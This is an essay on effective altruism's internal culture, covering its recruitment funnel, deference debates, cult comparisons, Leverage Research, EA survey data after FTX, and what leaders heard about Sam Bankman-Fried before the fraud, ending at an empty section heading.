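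CEA's diagram of this movement of people sorted them into an audience, followers, participants, contributors, a core and a leadership. It borrowed the marketing idea of a funnel, in which many enter at the top and few reach the bottom. In 2018 CEA said it was mostly trying to turn contributors into core members. Some of the recruitment is expensive. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, published a participant's account of Leaf, a ten-day summer school in 2022 that spent over £2,000 on each promising teenager.

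Gleiberman's best evidence is what leaders wrote in discussions among members. In 2011 a high-school student remarked on an online forum that 80,000 Hours, then under another name, always seemed to talk about lives saved. A pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can replied that this was exactly right for its public face, and that it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", meaning threats to human survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote in 2015 that the movement's public face could only be sending money to Africa. Some members objected, including Jan Kulveit, who ran a summer programme for gifted teenagers. He wrote in 2018 that the gap between what the movement told the public and what it told committed members made it resemble, "with some exaggeration", a conspiracy or a church.

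These posts show that some leaders chose their public examples strategically. They don't show how many newcomers felt tricked, because Gleiberman sought out posts by leaders and posts about recruitment, and she does not count how often each opinion appears. One member she quotes took several years to accept the case for the far future and "never felt duped". Gleiberman describes people who move down the funnel as being indoctrinated, but people who heard an argument and found it convincing would have written much the same posts. It would help to know whether people who also heard the best objections moved as far.

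Members' complaints seem to have had some effect. Ozy Brennan, a blogger in the movement, urged people in 2017 to say plainly which cause they thought best, and guides for organisers later warned against anything that felt like a "bait and switch". The argument took place on public websites, which makes a conspiracy less likely, though few newcomers would have found the threads.

Gleiberman also claims that the concern with AI was there from the beginning. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, an essay by a former university organiser, instead describes a movement that was built on modest sacrifice for the poor but lost its academic standards and became comfortable with luxury. Both accounts fit part of the record, since the founders in Oxford took AI risk seriously long before the people who controlled most of the money acted on it. Years before Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can,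 he was working with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who developed the idea of existential risk. But in 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, although he agreed with many of its most controversial views. Open Philanthropy changed its position on AI only in 2015.

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports that people inside the movement disagreed about the change. Its research on AI safety drew on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 and 15 later ones, with effective altruists and people in related circles in California and England. Interviewees described tension between "the elite of the movement" and activists. A researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the leaders' shift towards existential risk might feel out of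 touch to everyone else. Others called large estimates of future benefit "magic numbers", or said people had grown tired of the rigour that randomised trials demand.

The interviewees criticised their leaders and methods quite freely to a stranger who would not name them. This is evidence that members have doubts, but it doesn't show whether they hide them. A researcher could find out by comparing such interviews with what the same people post under their own names.

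### How AI safety researchers come to agree

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the AI safety community, which overlaps with effective altruism and has absorbed many of its ideas. They call it an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true. They looked at web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions for AI safety work.

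Their paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads its recommended books, takes a job at an AI company and spends spare time reading research on the same forums. Each step is sensible, but by the end the student's friends, employer and reading all come from one network, and the student would find it hard to notice a mistake that the network shares. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says this study points to a risk of intellectual monoculture in a field that relies heavily on trust and reputation. The 2026 paper proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials and document their tests, so that outsiders can check the claims without knowing anyone involved.

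Ahmed and colleagues show how a belief could spread for social reasons, but this doesn't mean the belief is false, and other fields also have jargon, gatekeepers and close networks. Social pressure can also discourage people from working on AI safety. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he would stop getting funding if he spent more time on AI safety, which his field then regarded as fringe.

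Ahmed is a critic of AI safety. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she describes it as a niche set of ideas that has captured policymakers' imaginations, and says that experts on the social side of AI should be heard at least as much as technical experts. That view probably affected which practices she thought worth explaining. But friendlier observers have noticed the same insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* grants that researchers avoided some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but suggests that they may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

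### The dispute about deference

Effective altruists argue among themselves about how much they should rely on one another's judgement. Joey Savoie (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, complained that he often met highly involved members who had taken their cause or career from others without investigating it. Savoie co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. He had no objection to a busy newcomer giving 10% to whatever GiveWell recommends. He was worried about people like his invented example Sally, who has spent years in the movement, knows of good projects that others have missed, and still splits her donation evenly between the EA Funds because their managers must know better. He thought that members should defer less as they learn more, and suggested roughly where the line might fall:

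| Member's experience | Reasonable to defer on | Better to investigate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One book, an hour a week or less for under a year | Which charities are best | Whether GiveWell is the best evaluator |
| Three books, a year or two in a local group | Which overlooked causes deserve a look | Which cause to focus on |
| Two years leading a group and one in an EA job | What a given organisation should plan | Their own ethical trade-offs |
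| Years of full-time work | How two similar charities compare | The biggest weaknesses in the movement's views |

In the replies, Daniel Kokotajlo asked what Savoie was comparing the movement with. He thought law students and graduate students defer too but just say "I think X", while effective altruists say when they are deferring and so look more deferential. Another commenter answered that the right comparison was with the independent thinking the movement claims to practise. Kokotajlo agreed and said he would like members to defer less.

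The philosopher Stefan Schubert thought that many effective altruists defer too little. He argued that people generally give their own opinions too much weight just because they are their own, and that critics on the Forum have often thought about a question for less time than the people they criticise. Savoie replied that hours of thought are a poor guide, since a research institute may hire people who already share its views. He added that experienced people had advised against starting either Charity Entrepreneurship or FTX, both of which he presented as successes. FTX collapsed five months later, so its example supports Schubert's view better than Savoie's.

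Schubert's argument works only if the people who agree have reached their opinions independently. Suppose a member starts with even odds that a charity is sound, and that a careful investigator is three times as likely to approve a sound charity as an unsound one. If ten people have each investigated independently and approved, the member should multiply the odds by three ten times, to 59,049 to 1. If one person investigated and the other nine are repeating the verdict, the odds are 3 to 1, which leaves a one-in-four chance that the charity is unsound. The member hears ten respected people recommend the charity in both cases. In the second case, nobody has lied, and each of the nine may have been sensible to trust the investigator.

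Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, also describes this problem, and adds that when the person at the start of a long chain of deference changes their mind, the people at the end may not hear about it for a long time. He wants members to say openly when they are deferring. He also thinks effective altruists are too reluctant to ask for ordinary obedience at work. An employee can follow a plan while privately doubting it, but an organisation that won't just give instructions may pressure its staff to believe in the plan, which does more damage to their thinking.

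Emrik, a commenter on Savoie's post, showed that hearing from an apparent sceptic can be a reason to become more confident. Suppose two people first give a claim odds of 1 to 6. One finds evidence that raises the odds to 2 to 1. The other, working from separate evidence, ends at 1 to 2 and sounds doubtful. Because the second person's odds have tripled, the first should triple theirs too, to 6 to 1, rather than split the difference at even odds. The first person can work this out without seeing the second's evidence, but must know the second's starting odds and that their evidence was separate.

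Everyone in this dispute expects to see a lot of agreement, so agreement can't settle it. One useful test would be to ask each supporter of a popular belief what they checked for themselves, then count the separate investigations. Another would be to see whether members defer mostly where experts have an advantage. An expert probably knows more than a student about malaria nets but may not know more about how much a chicken's suffering matters, so heavy deference on the second question would support Savoie. One commenter found it suspicious that so many members agree on philosophical questions about the far future. But people who disagree may never join, which could produce the same agreement without any deference.

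Researchers can also ask people not to defer, as the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) did by asking AI safety researchers to answer from their own picture of the world. This is worth doing, though people who have spent years in a community can't easily separate their own views from its influence. Comparisons with other groups would answer Kokotajlo's question, but so far there are only impressions, such as one member's view that environmentalists, Unitarians and academics all defer more than effective altruists.

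### Is effective altruism a cult?

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once held longtermist views and now campaigns against them, has called the movement cult-like, citing its admired leaders, its recruitment of young people, its promise of a technological paradise and its warnings of extinction. Others have called effective altruism a secular religion. Members are uneasy about the comparison too. Gleiberman found them talking about how to "convert" people and then worrying that this sounded bad. A researcher at Bostrom's institute told Taillandier and colleagues that he hoped his work was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

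Many sociologists avoid the word "cult" because people mostly use it for groups they dislike. But research on high-demand groups offers criteria for identifying them. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied prisoners whom the Chinese government had tried to re-educate. The first technique he described, in 1961, was control over what people can hear and say. He later wrote that one mark of a cult is a leader who becomes an object of worship. Other scholars emphasise what members lose by leaving.

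Effective altruism has little control over the information its members see. They read hostile articles, argue about them in public and upvote some of them. CEA does influence what people read by writing courses for university groups, and its advice on interviews affects what outsiders hear. Gleiberman thinks that the movement's encouragement to "take ideas seriously" means, in practice, taking one set of unusual ideas seriously. That would be a fairly common bias in political and academic groups, but nobody stops members from reading opposing views.

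Leaving effective altruism is easy for some people and hard for others. Sarah left London's group with a thank-you, and the 10% pledge is not legally binding. Members who depend on the movement for work and housing have more to lose, though no rule requires friends to shun those who leave. Easy exit doesn't prove much about whether a movement is harmful. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed people who attended workshops run by the Unification Church, often called the Moonies, in London in 1979. About nine in ten never joined, and many of those who did soon left.

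The movement also lacks a leader who cannot be challenged. Its best-known figures disagree about causes, and none can give orders to the rest. Singer has criticised the focus on the far future. A defender of Torres's view could reply that a movement can press people to conform through grants and reputation even without a single leader. That is a fair criticism, but it describes the ordinary power of employers and funders, and calling the movement a cult makes it harder to see which safeguards would help.

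The problem of the ten endorsements also applies to critics. Gleiberman cites Torres, Taillandier and colleagues cite a paper that Torres co-wrote, and Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* is an interview with Torres and Ahmed about papers in the same journal issue. These critics did their own research, but when several of them call the movement a religion, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never read one another.

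### Leverage Research

A small group within a movement can pass some of these tests even if the movement as a whole fails them. Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 to improve the world through a new theory of the human mind. Gleiberman lists it among the organisations that formed under the movement's name, and it helped organise the first large gatherings of effective altruists. By the late 2010s a few dozen people belonged to Leverage and related projects, mostly in Oakland, California. Many of them lived together and practised intensive psychological techniques on one another. The group broke up in 2019.

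Zoe Curzi, a member of Leverage Research for its last two years, published the essay *My Experience with Leverage Research* in October 2021. She described hours-long sessions in which colleagues searched one another's minds for hidden beliefs, and a belief that the group was one of very few that could save the world. She wrote that towards the end, factions suspected each other of planting harmful influences, which some members called "demons". She had symptoms of trauma long after she left, and had been afraid to speak. That December another former member, Cathleen, published a long account that described serious problems but defended much of what the group had attempted, and objected to outsiders' simple picture of it.

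Anders responded to Curzi with a public letter of sympathy. Leverage then ran an inquiry and published its findings in 2022, acknowledging mistakes and reporting that members' experiences had ranged from very good to very bad. Leverage had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though Cathleen's account also gives it some support. People with strong feelings are the most likely to write essays, so neither the essays nor the inquiry can show what a typical member went through.

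Leverage comes much closer than effective altruism does to meeting the criteria for high-demand groups. Anders was the founder, the employer and the author of the theory that members used to interpret their own minds. A member who doubted him could therefore be told, sincerely, that the doubt was a psychological problem to work on. This is very close to what Weber thought happened to people who questioned a charismatic leader. Members also risked losing their work, home and friends at once.

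Leverage was only loosely part of effective altruism by the end, and many people in the movement distrusted it. But nobody had the authority to inspect it, and open argument on the EA Forum did little to help someone who lived and worked with the people she was afraid of. Curzi published her essay two years after the group dissolved, when her former colleagues no longer controlled her job or home.

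## What members report in surveys

Interviews and essays can show that some effective altruists distrust their leaders or regret joining, but not how many. The main attempt to count them is the EA Survey, which began in 2014 and which Rethink Priorities, a research organisation inside the movement, now runs. People choose whether to answer, and nobody has a list of members from which to draw a random sample. The researchers suspect that people on the edges of the movement answer less often than those at its centre.

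### The weeks after FTX

The 2022 survey opened on 31 October, a few days before news about FTX began to break. In December the researchers worked with CEA to add questions about the crisis, and sent a separate link to people who had already finished. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, which appeared the following March, covers 1,312 people, 300 of whom used the separate link.

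Respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community from 1 to 10, and then recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points and the median fell from 8 to 7. Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied than they recalled being at the start of November, 53% were equally satisfied and 4% were more satisfied. Most of the declines were a single point, but about one respondent in twenty reported a drop of three points or more.

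The comparison relies on people's memories, and the error in those may be as large as the fall itself. A year later, the researchers asked some of the same people how satisfied they had been just after the collapse. They recalled an average of 6.9, but had answered 7.4 at the time. They may have been thinking of a low point some weeks later, when more had come out. The researchers also checked for a fall without relying on memory. The main survey had stayed open throughout, so they could plot satisfaction by the date of each answer, and it fell after the news broke among both more and less engaged members.

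Members' doubts were mostly about institutions. The crisis had given 58% concerns about the central organisations, 55% about the community and its norms, and 48% about the organisations' leaders. They were divided over what should follow:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The crisis has given me concerns about EA principles or philosophy | 25% | 66% |
| The community has responded well so far | 47% | 21% |
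| It should spend significant time on reflection, at the cost of other priorities | 47% | 37% |
| I want the community to look very different as a result | 39% | 42% |

Rethink Priorities also asked whether people had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders, other than staff of FTX or of Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Of those who answered, 31% said they had. Large majorities still tended to trust CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, though CEA was the least trusted of the three. Nobody had asked these questions before FTX collapsed, so there are no earlier results to compare with.

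The most engaged members worried more than others about the central organisations and their leaders, and less about the philosophy. They also trusted Open Philanthropy more and CEA less. Members who prioritised risks to humanity's long-term future were less concerned on every question than those who prioritised global poverty and mental health.

The people who answered the FTX questions were fairly typical of those who took the survey. Rethink Priorities reported that 80.1% of those invited to answer the questions did so, close to the 83.1% who had agreed to answer optional questions before the crisis. Men were somewhat more likely than others to take part (81.9% versus 76.3%). Since men were less worried on several questions, the results may slightly understate concern.

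### A year later

The next survey ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024 and drew only 398 people, so most of its figures have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Some were respondents to earlier surveys who had agreed to take more and were invited by email. Most of the rest came from an EA Forum post, *Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment*, and were less satisfied than those who came by email.

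Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 in the survey taken just after FTX collapsed. When asked whether they wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, 46% agreed at least somewhat and 26% disagreed. This figure isn't comparable with the 39% who had wanted a very different community a year earlier, because the question had changed. Of the respondents, 41% agreed that "EA currently has a vacuum of leadership" and 22% disagreed. One of the researchers gave this result little weight because they thought the wording was somewhat leading and likely to attract agreement from anyone who was unhappy in general.

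Respondents could write in their own reasons for dissatisfaction, and 304 did. Of these answers, 22% named the choice of causes as a very important factor, 20% leadership, 19% diversity and fairness, 18% scandals, and 13% FTX itself. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had slipped since 2022, although most respondents still trusted both.

Members had also changed their behavior over the previous year, with 39% becoming less engaged and 29% more engaged. The most common specific change, reported by 31%, was to stop referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its ideas and projects. They may have been avoiding a damaged brand without having changed their minds about anything, so public use of the name became a poor guide to how many people still agreed with the movement.

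### The most recent results

The latest full EA Survey opened in December 2024 and had 2,078 respondents. Satisfaction averaged 7.11, and 47% gave a score of 8 or more. The averages in 2020 and 2022 were 7.26 and 7.16, and the researchers found no significant decline. However, the 2022 average mixes answers from before and after the FTX news, so it is not a clear baseline. Respondents in December 2022 recalled satisfaction of about 7.5 before the collapse. If they remembered correctly, 7.11 would be only a partial recovery. An earlier, smaller survey found an average of 6.77, but it recruited people differently, so it is unclear how much of the rise since then was real.

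The averages differ by gender and by how involved people are:

| Group (2024) | Satisfaction, 1–10 | Likelihood of still being involved in three years, 1–7 | EA had worsened their mental health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 7.24 | 5.58 | 13.5% |
| Women, non-binary and others | 6.88 | 5.41 | 16% |
| Highly engaged | 7.33 | 5.71 | 18.3% |
| Less engaged | 6.83 | 5.27 | 8.9% |

The gaps in satisfaction and in likelihood of staying remained after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. The gender gap was almost the same size as in the previous survey, so FTX didn't cause it. Highly engaged members were more likely than others to say that EA had harmed their mental health, and also more likely to say that it had helped (39.9% against 32.9%), as one would expect if the movement takes up more of their lives.

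About 86% thought they would probably still be involved in three years, close to the 84.1% in the *EA Survey 2022*. The 2024 report on satisfaction gives no figures for trust in leaders, so the most recent seem to be from the winter of 2023–24.

### How bad was the damage?

These numbers could mean that the damage was modest. Average satisfaction fell by about half a point and stayed around 7, most people trusted the main organisations, and two-thirds of respondents had no new doubts about the philosophy. The damage might have been much worse, given that the movement's most famous donor had just committed one of the largest frauds in recent history.

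The other reading is that trust in leaders fell sharply, including among the people best placed to judge them. A half-point drop is also larger than it looks, because people who would rate a voluntary community 3 out of 10 have mostly stopped answering its surveys. One commenter on the results had only ever seen averages between about 7 and 9.5 on similar scales, and the drop is a fifth of that range.

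The two readings are compatible, because someone can enjoy their local group and believe in bed nets, yet distrust leaders who they think handled a crisis badly. Engaged members probably did know more about the organisations than newcomers did. But few of them had seen leaders' dealings with Bankman-Fried, and in December 2022 leaders were following legal advice to say little in public. One member wrote that this silence, and the lack of visible change afterwards, had reduced their trust. So the 31% is better evidence of how leaders handled the crisis than of what they had known beforehand.

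Some of the fall in trust may also be healthy if members had been trusting leaders without checking. Another member did not want the old kind of trust back, remembering a time when people deferred to William MacAskill and commented on his biceps.

### The people who had left

All these surveys have a problem called survivorship bias, the error that comes from studying only those who remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of members stay and rate the community 7.5 on average, while the 10% who left would have rated it 4. A survey of the remaining members reports 7.5. The true figure for everyone is:

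0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.75 + 0.4 = 7.15

Suppose 10% of members left, with an average satisfaction of 4, while those who stayed averaged 7.5. A survey would show 7.15 before they left and 7.5 afterwards, although nobody had become happier. If 20% had left, the average including them would be 6.8. There would be no bias if the people who left were as satisfied as those who stayed, as someone who drops out after having a baby might be.

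Nobody knows how many people left effective altruism after FTX. Most respondents log in or give an email address, so researchers can match their answers across surveys. About three-quarters of the 2022 respondents they could track did not reappear in 2024, though many will have skipped a long questionnaire or used another address. The matched data gave little support to one reader's suspicion that left-wing members in particular had quit over the scandals, since 77% of those on the left were missing, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre.

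Long-standing members are the least satisfied. In the 2024 survey, people who joined before 2010 had an average satisfaction of 6.25, compared with 7.55 for people who joined in 2024. If unhappy people were steadily leaving, the long-standing members who remained should be the most satisfied. Either members become disenchanted over time, or the early joiners were always harder to please. In both cases, recruiting newcomers raises the average without fixing what bothers long-standing members.

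Earlier attempts to measure departures had the same problem. In *EA Survey 2018 Series*, Wildeford (2019) estimated how long people stay, and commenters on the post discussed how uneven response rates make the true figure hard to estimate. *More empirical data on ‘value drift’* used other samples, including people who had attended a CEA weekend, and found lower drop-out among the highly engaged. If that was still true after FTX, survivorship bias would distort the figures for casual members more than those for core members.

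Information about why people leave is mostly second-hand. In 2021, *Retention in EA* reported conversations with about twenty people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, most of them organisers of local groups. The reasons they gave for members leaving were an inability to contribute, poor cultural fit or conflict with other members, burnout, and events such as moving house or having a child. Organisers can only pass on what departing members told them, and someone who left because of a friend's conduct might well have said they were leaving because of a move.

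### Misconduct and withheld criticism

None of the three surveys has published figures on whether respondents had seen misconduct, reported it, or kept a criticism to themselves. The predictions about silence depend on these things. A member who rates the community 8 out of 10 may have decided not to post something about a funder, and the score would not show it.

The movement tried to collect data on harassment. The Forum's list of reports under *Effective Altruism Survey* includes a March 2018 request for comments on possible harassment questions. In 2023 Catherine, from CEA's Community Health team, announced a project on the experiences of women, non-binary and trans people in the movement. The team planned to combine survey answers, event feedback and complaints, and a commenter asked whether the results would be public. That December the team commissioned an EA Climate and Harassment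 Survey, which ran alongside the follow-up on FTX. In May 2026 a member looking for evidence for the Forum post *EA sexual harassment* could find no published output from the 2023 project, which had included about 40 interviews.

The sexual harassment figures that members cite come from a survey of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. Among women who took it, 18% of those who identified with EA reported ever having been sexually harassed at work, compared with 20% of the others. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. These are lifetime rates, so they include harassment that happened before a woman had heard of the movement, and the blog's author doubted that any conclusions could be drawn from them.

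A woman's reply to the 2026 post shows why complaints can't replace a survey. She wrote that people had made unwelcome advances at more than half of the roughly ten EA conferences she had attended, and that she couldn't recall this happening at about twenty other professional conferences. She reported none of it because each incident felt minor, reporting seemed more trouble than it was worth, and she wanted to stay on good terms with some of the people involved. She was also often unsure whether the behaviour broke any rule, since the same people met at the conference and at the party afterwards. She might have answered no to a survey that asked only whether she had experienced "harassment".

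A better survey would therefore describe particular acts, such as a flirtatious message sent through a conference app, and ask whether each had happened in an EA setting in the past year. It would then ask whom the respondent told and what that person did, or why they told nobody. It could also ask whether respondents had held back an objection to an organisation, funder or leader, and what they expected to happen if they spoke. Avula and colleagues' question at Amnesty, where 49% did not feel able to challenge the status quo, would provide a comparison. Researchers could test Hirschman's prediction about members who can't easily leave by asking how much of a person's income and housing depends on the movement.

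Reaching the right people is harder than writing the questions. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open community that writes technical standards for the internet, sends an anonymous survey to every address on its mailing lists except those that have opted out. Daley reports in *IETF annual survey of all mailing list subscribers* that the survey does not record respondents' IP addresses. CEA knows who has attended its conferences, so a researcher could survey a random sample of everyone who attended in the past five years, including people who have since stopped coming, and publish the response rate.

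Anonymity would have a price. The email addresses that let researchers follow people from one survey to the next may also make a grant-holder careful about criticising a grant-maker. One way round this is to let chance protect each answer. The respondent tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what any single yes means, but if *p* is the true share of people who have withheld a criticism, then:

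Share saying yes = 0.5 + 0.5*p*

If 60% say yes, *p* is 20%. Half the sample could answer the same question directly, and if only 12% of them said yes, the gap would suggest that some people hide that they are hiding something, a form of preference falsification. The coin adds noise, so with 1,000 answers the estimate would be accurate to within about six points, compared with two or three if the same number answered directly.

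Who runs the survey also matters. CEA helped produce the 2022 questions, which asked members how much they trusted CEA. The results were unflattering to CEA, so there is no sign that its involvement softened them, but a member with a complaint about CEA's staff might not have answered freely. Using an outside firm that had promised in advance to publish the totals would remove that worry and make it harder to withhold an unwelcome result.

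## The warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed

Surveys taken after FTX collapsed measured how many members had lost trust in their leaders, but could not show what those leaders had heard beforehand. Journalists, former employees and one of the leaders have since given accounts, and a criminal trial revealed how the company worked. The accounts agree on most of the events and differ mainly on what people who complained about Sam Bankman-Fried said at the time.

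### Recruitment and Alameda

William MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2012 or 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacAskill described their first lunch in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (2024). Bankman-Fried told him that his parents, both Stanford law professors, had raised him as a consequentialist, judging actions only by their results. He was already active on an online forum about utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism that aims for the greatest total wellbeing. They discussed "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the pay. Six months later Bankman-Fried had an internship at Jane Street, a trading firm. MacAskill thought he might have given away half of what he earned there.

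In autumn 2017 Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of CEA. The fullest account of its first months is TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). Almost all the early employees were effective altruists, and the founders planned to give half the profits to EA causes. Two EA donors supplied most of the early money. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether. People who knew the firm told TIME that other backers would have taken months to find and offered worse terms. Shared membership in the movement thus replaced many of the checks that a new business normally faces.

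### The walkout of 2018

By early 2018 Alameda's managers did not know how much money the firm had. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that Alameda had no clear record of its trades and that Bankman-Fried kept all the firm's money in one pool. Colleagues believed he had agreed to hold 40% of the company and then registered himself as its sole owner. Three former employees said he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

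In early April, four executives confronted Bankman-Fried at the firm's office in Berkeley. In a prepared document, they called him negligent and unethical, accused him of misreporting numbers to investors, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered to buy him out and said they would resign if he stayed. He sat in silence, walked out, and refused the next day. The four resigned, and about half of the thirty employees left too.

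One former employee gave a more mixed account in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023), describing Bankman-Fried as a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings and played video games instead of talking. But the employee also wrote that Bankman-Fried let them advise job applicants not to join, did not ask them to promise to keep quiet, and paid them for a promised stake in the firm without a signed contract. The employee agreed that the accounting was bad, and regretted not predicting that it would stay bad as the company grew.

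People also disagree about whether the dispute was over ethics or management. According to Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*, Alameda had lost track of about $4 million, and managers clashed with Bankman-Fried over whether to tell investors. In a reply to MacAskill's later account, someone who had helped plan the confrontation said they had checked the agenda and the missing money was not on it. Another reply said Bankman-Fried had promised not to run a trading program unattended, then did so anyway. Breaking such a promise is both reckless and dishonest, so the problem involved both management and ethics.

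The walkout also removed the people most willing to challenge Bankman-Fried, a cost of easy exit that Hirschman had warned about. Bankman-Fried moved to Hong Kong and rebuilt the firm with a small group of allies, including Caroline Ellison, who later ran it.

### Who heard the complaints

According to TIME, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and to Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran Bankman-Fried's foundation. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. They reportedly told him and Beckstead that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had been caught lying and refused to follow standard business practices. In an email to other leaders, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". TIME relied on seven people, most of them anonymous, and on emails and documents from the time.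 Its account fits earlier reporting in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*.

MacAskill declined to answer TIME's questions while a law firm was investigating on behalf of Effective Ventures (EV). A year later, in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024), he recalled hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and inclined to double down instead of accepting a lower return. A reader pointed out that this list doesn't mention dishonesty. Several people who had left Alameda, or reduced their investment, read a draft of his account and said it was accurate. Both accounts could be right if different people stressed different things, but the difference matters because dishonesty, unlike recklessness, should worry everyone and not only investors.

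Bouscal also told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. The accusation is second-hand, though Bouscal was with Mac Aulay at the airport in Stockholm and spoke to her straight after the call. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that the conversation had been heated but, as he remembered it, about something else. When he asked the other person, they did not think he had meant to intimidate them.

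Bankman-Fried sat on the board of CEA's American charity throughout this period. MacAskill asked the investor closest to the dispute whether to remove Bankman-Fried, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee suggested that Bankman-Fried leave, partly because CEA now employed former Alameda staff who were unhappy with him. He stepped down in 2019 when CEA reformed the board. One person told TIME that CEA had carried out an internal inquiry that year, partly led by MacAskill.

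### Funder and public face

Bankman-Fried started FTX in spring 2019, and by the end of 2021 investors valued it at about $40 billion. MacAskill had not been in touch with him during 2020, but in early 2021 he asked Bankman-Fried whether he still planned to give his money away. In November 2021 Beckstead became president of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill soon became an unpaid adviser to its main programme, the FTX Future Fund. TIME found that in less than nine months the fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes. About $33 million went to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to CEA.

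MacAskill told podcast audiences that Bankman-Fried planned to give away 99% of his wealth, and praised him for driving a Toyota Corolla. He had also visited the $30 million penthouse in the Bahamas that Bankman-Fried shared with nine others. He accepted a colleague's explanation that the islands had few suitable homes. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, who was interested in investing. MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

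MacAskill did try to keep some distance between EA and FTX. Bankman-Fried wanted to put the FTX name on all his giving, and MacAskill persuaded him to give the Future Fund a separate brand. But MacAskill was worried about tying a charity to a cryptocurrency company, and says doubts about Bankman-Fried's character played no part.

### The fraud and the courts

FTX assured customers that their deposits were safe while letting Alameda spend them. Gary Wang, an FTX co-founder, testified that he had changed its software to let Alameda's account, unlike other customers', go far below zero. The money went into investments, property, political donations and charitable gifts. In November 2022 someone leaked an Alameda balance sheet, customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX could not pay them. The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion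 for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

Ellison, Wang and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion, as Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reported. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026), and the appeals court ruled against him again in August. In September he asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a trial like his and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine, according to Law360's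 *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The Court does not appear to have decided yet whether to hear the case.

### What the leaders knew

People often accuse EA's leaders of having "known about" Bankman-Fried, a phrase that can mean several things.

There is no evidence that the leaders of EA charities knew about the fraud. Prosecutors dated it from 2019, after the Alameda staff had left, and none of the people who complained told TIME that they had warned of a specific crime. EV's outside investigators also found no evidence that the leaders knew. But Ellison and Singh, who did know, were effective altruists. In September 2022 MacAskill heard that FTX was raising money in the Middle East, thought this odd, and asked Singh whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh said no. At the trial, Singh testified that he had learned that same month that Alameda owed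 customers billions it could not repay.

The leaders had reason to doubt Bankman-Fried's character. Alameda's entire senior management had complained about him, including Mac Aulay, a former head of CEA, and half the firm's staff had just quit. Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of old quarrels at CEA, which may have made it easier to treat the complaints as her word against his. That is a poor excuse, because many others had left for similar reasons.

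The failure to pass on or act on these doubts is harder to judge, because the leaders did take some action. CEA discussed his place on its board, and he left it. But MacAskill does not seem to have told Musk or the podcast audiences about the walkout. A charity can accept a legal gift from someone it has doubts about, provided it checks the source of the money. It does not have to praise the donor's character, and vouching for him to a stranger goes further. The evidence of a mistake is strongest for the praise and the vouching, since MacAskill could have said less with almost no downside and without accusing anyone.

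### Why the doubts had so little effect

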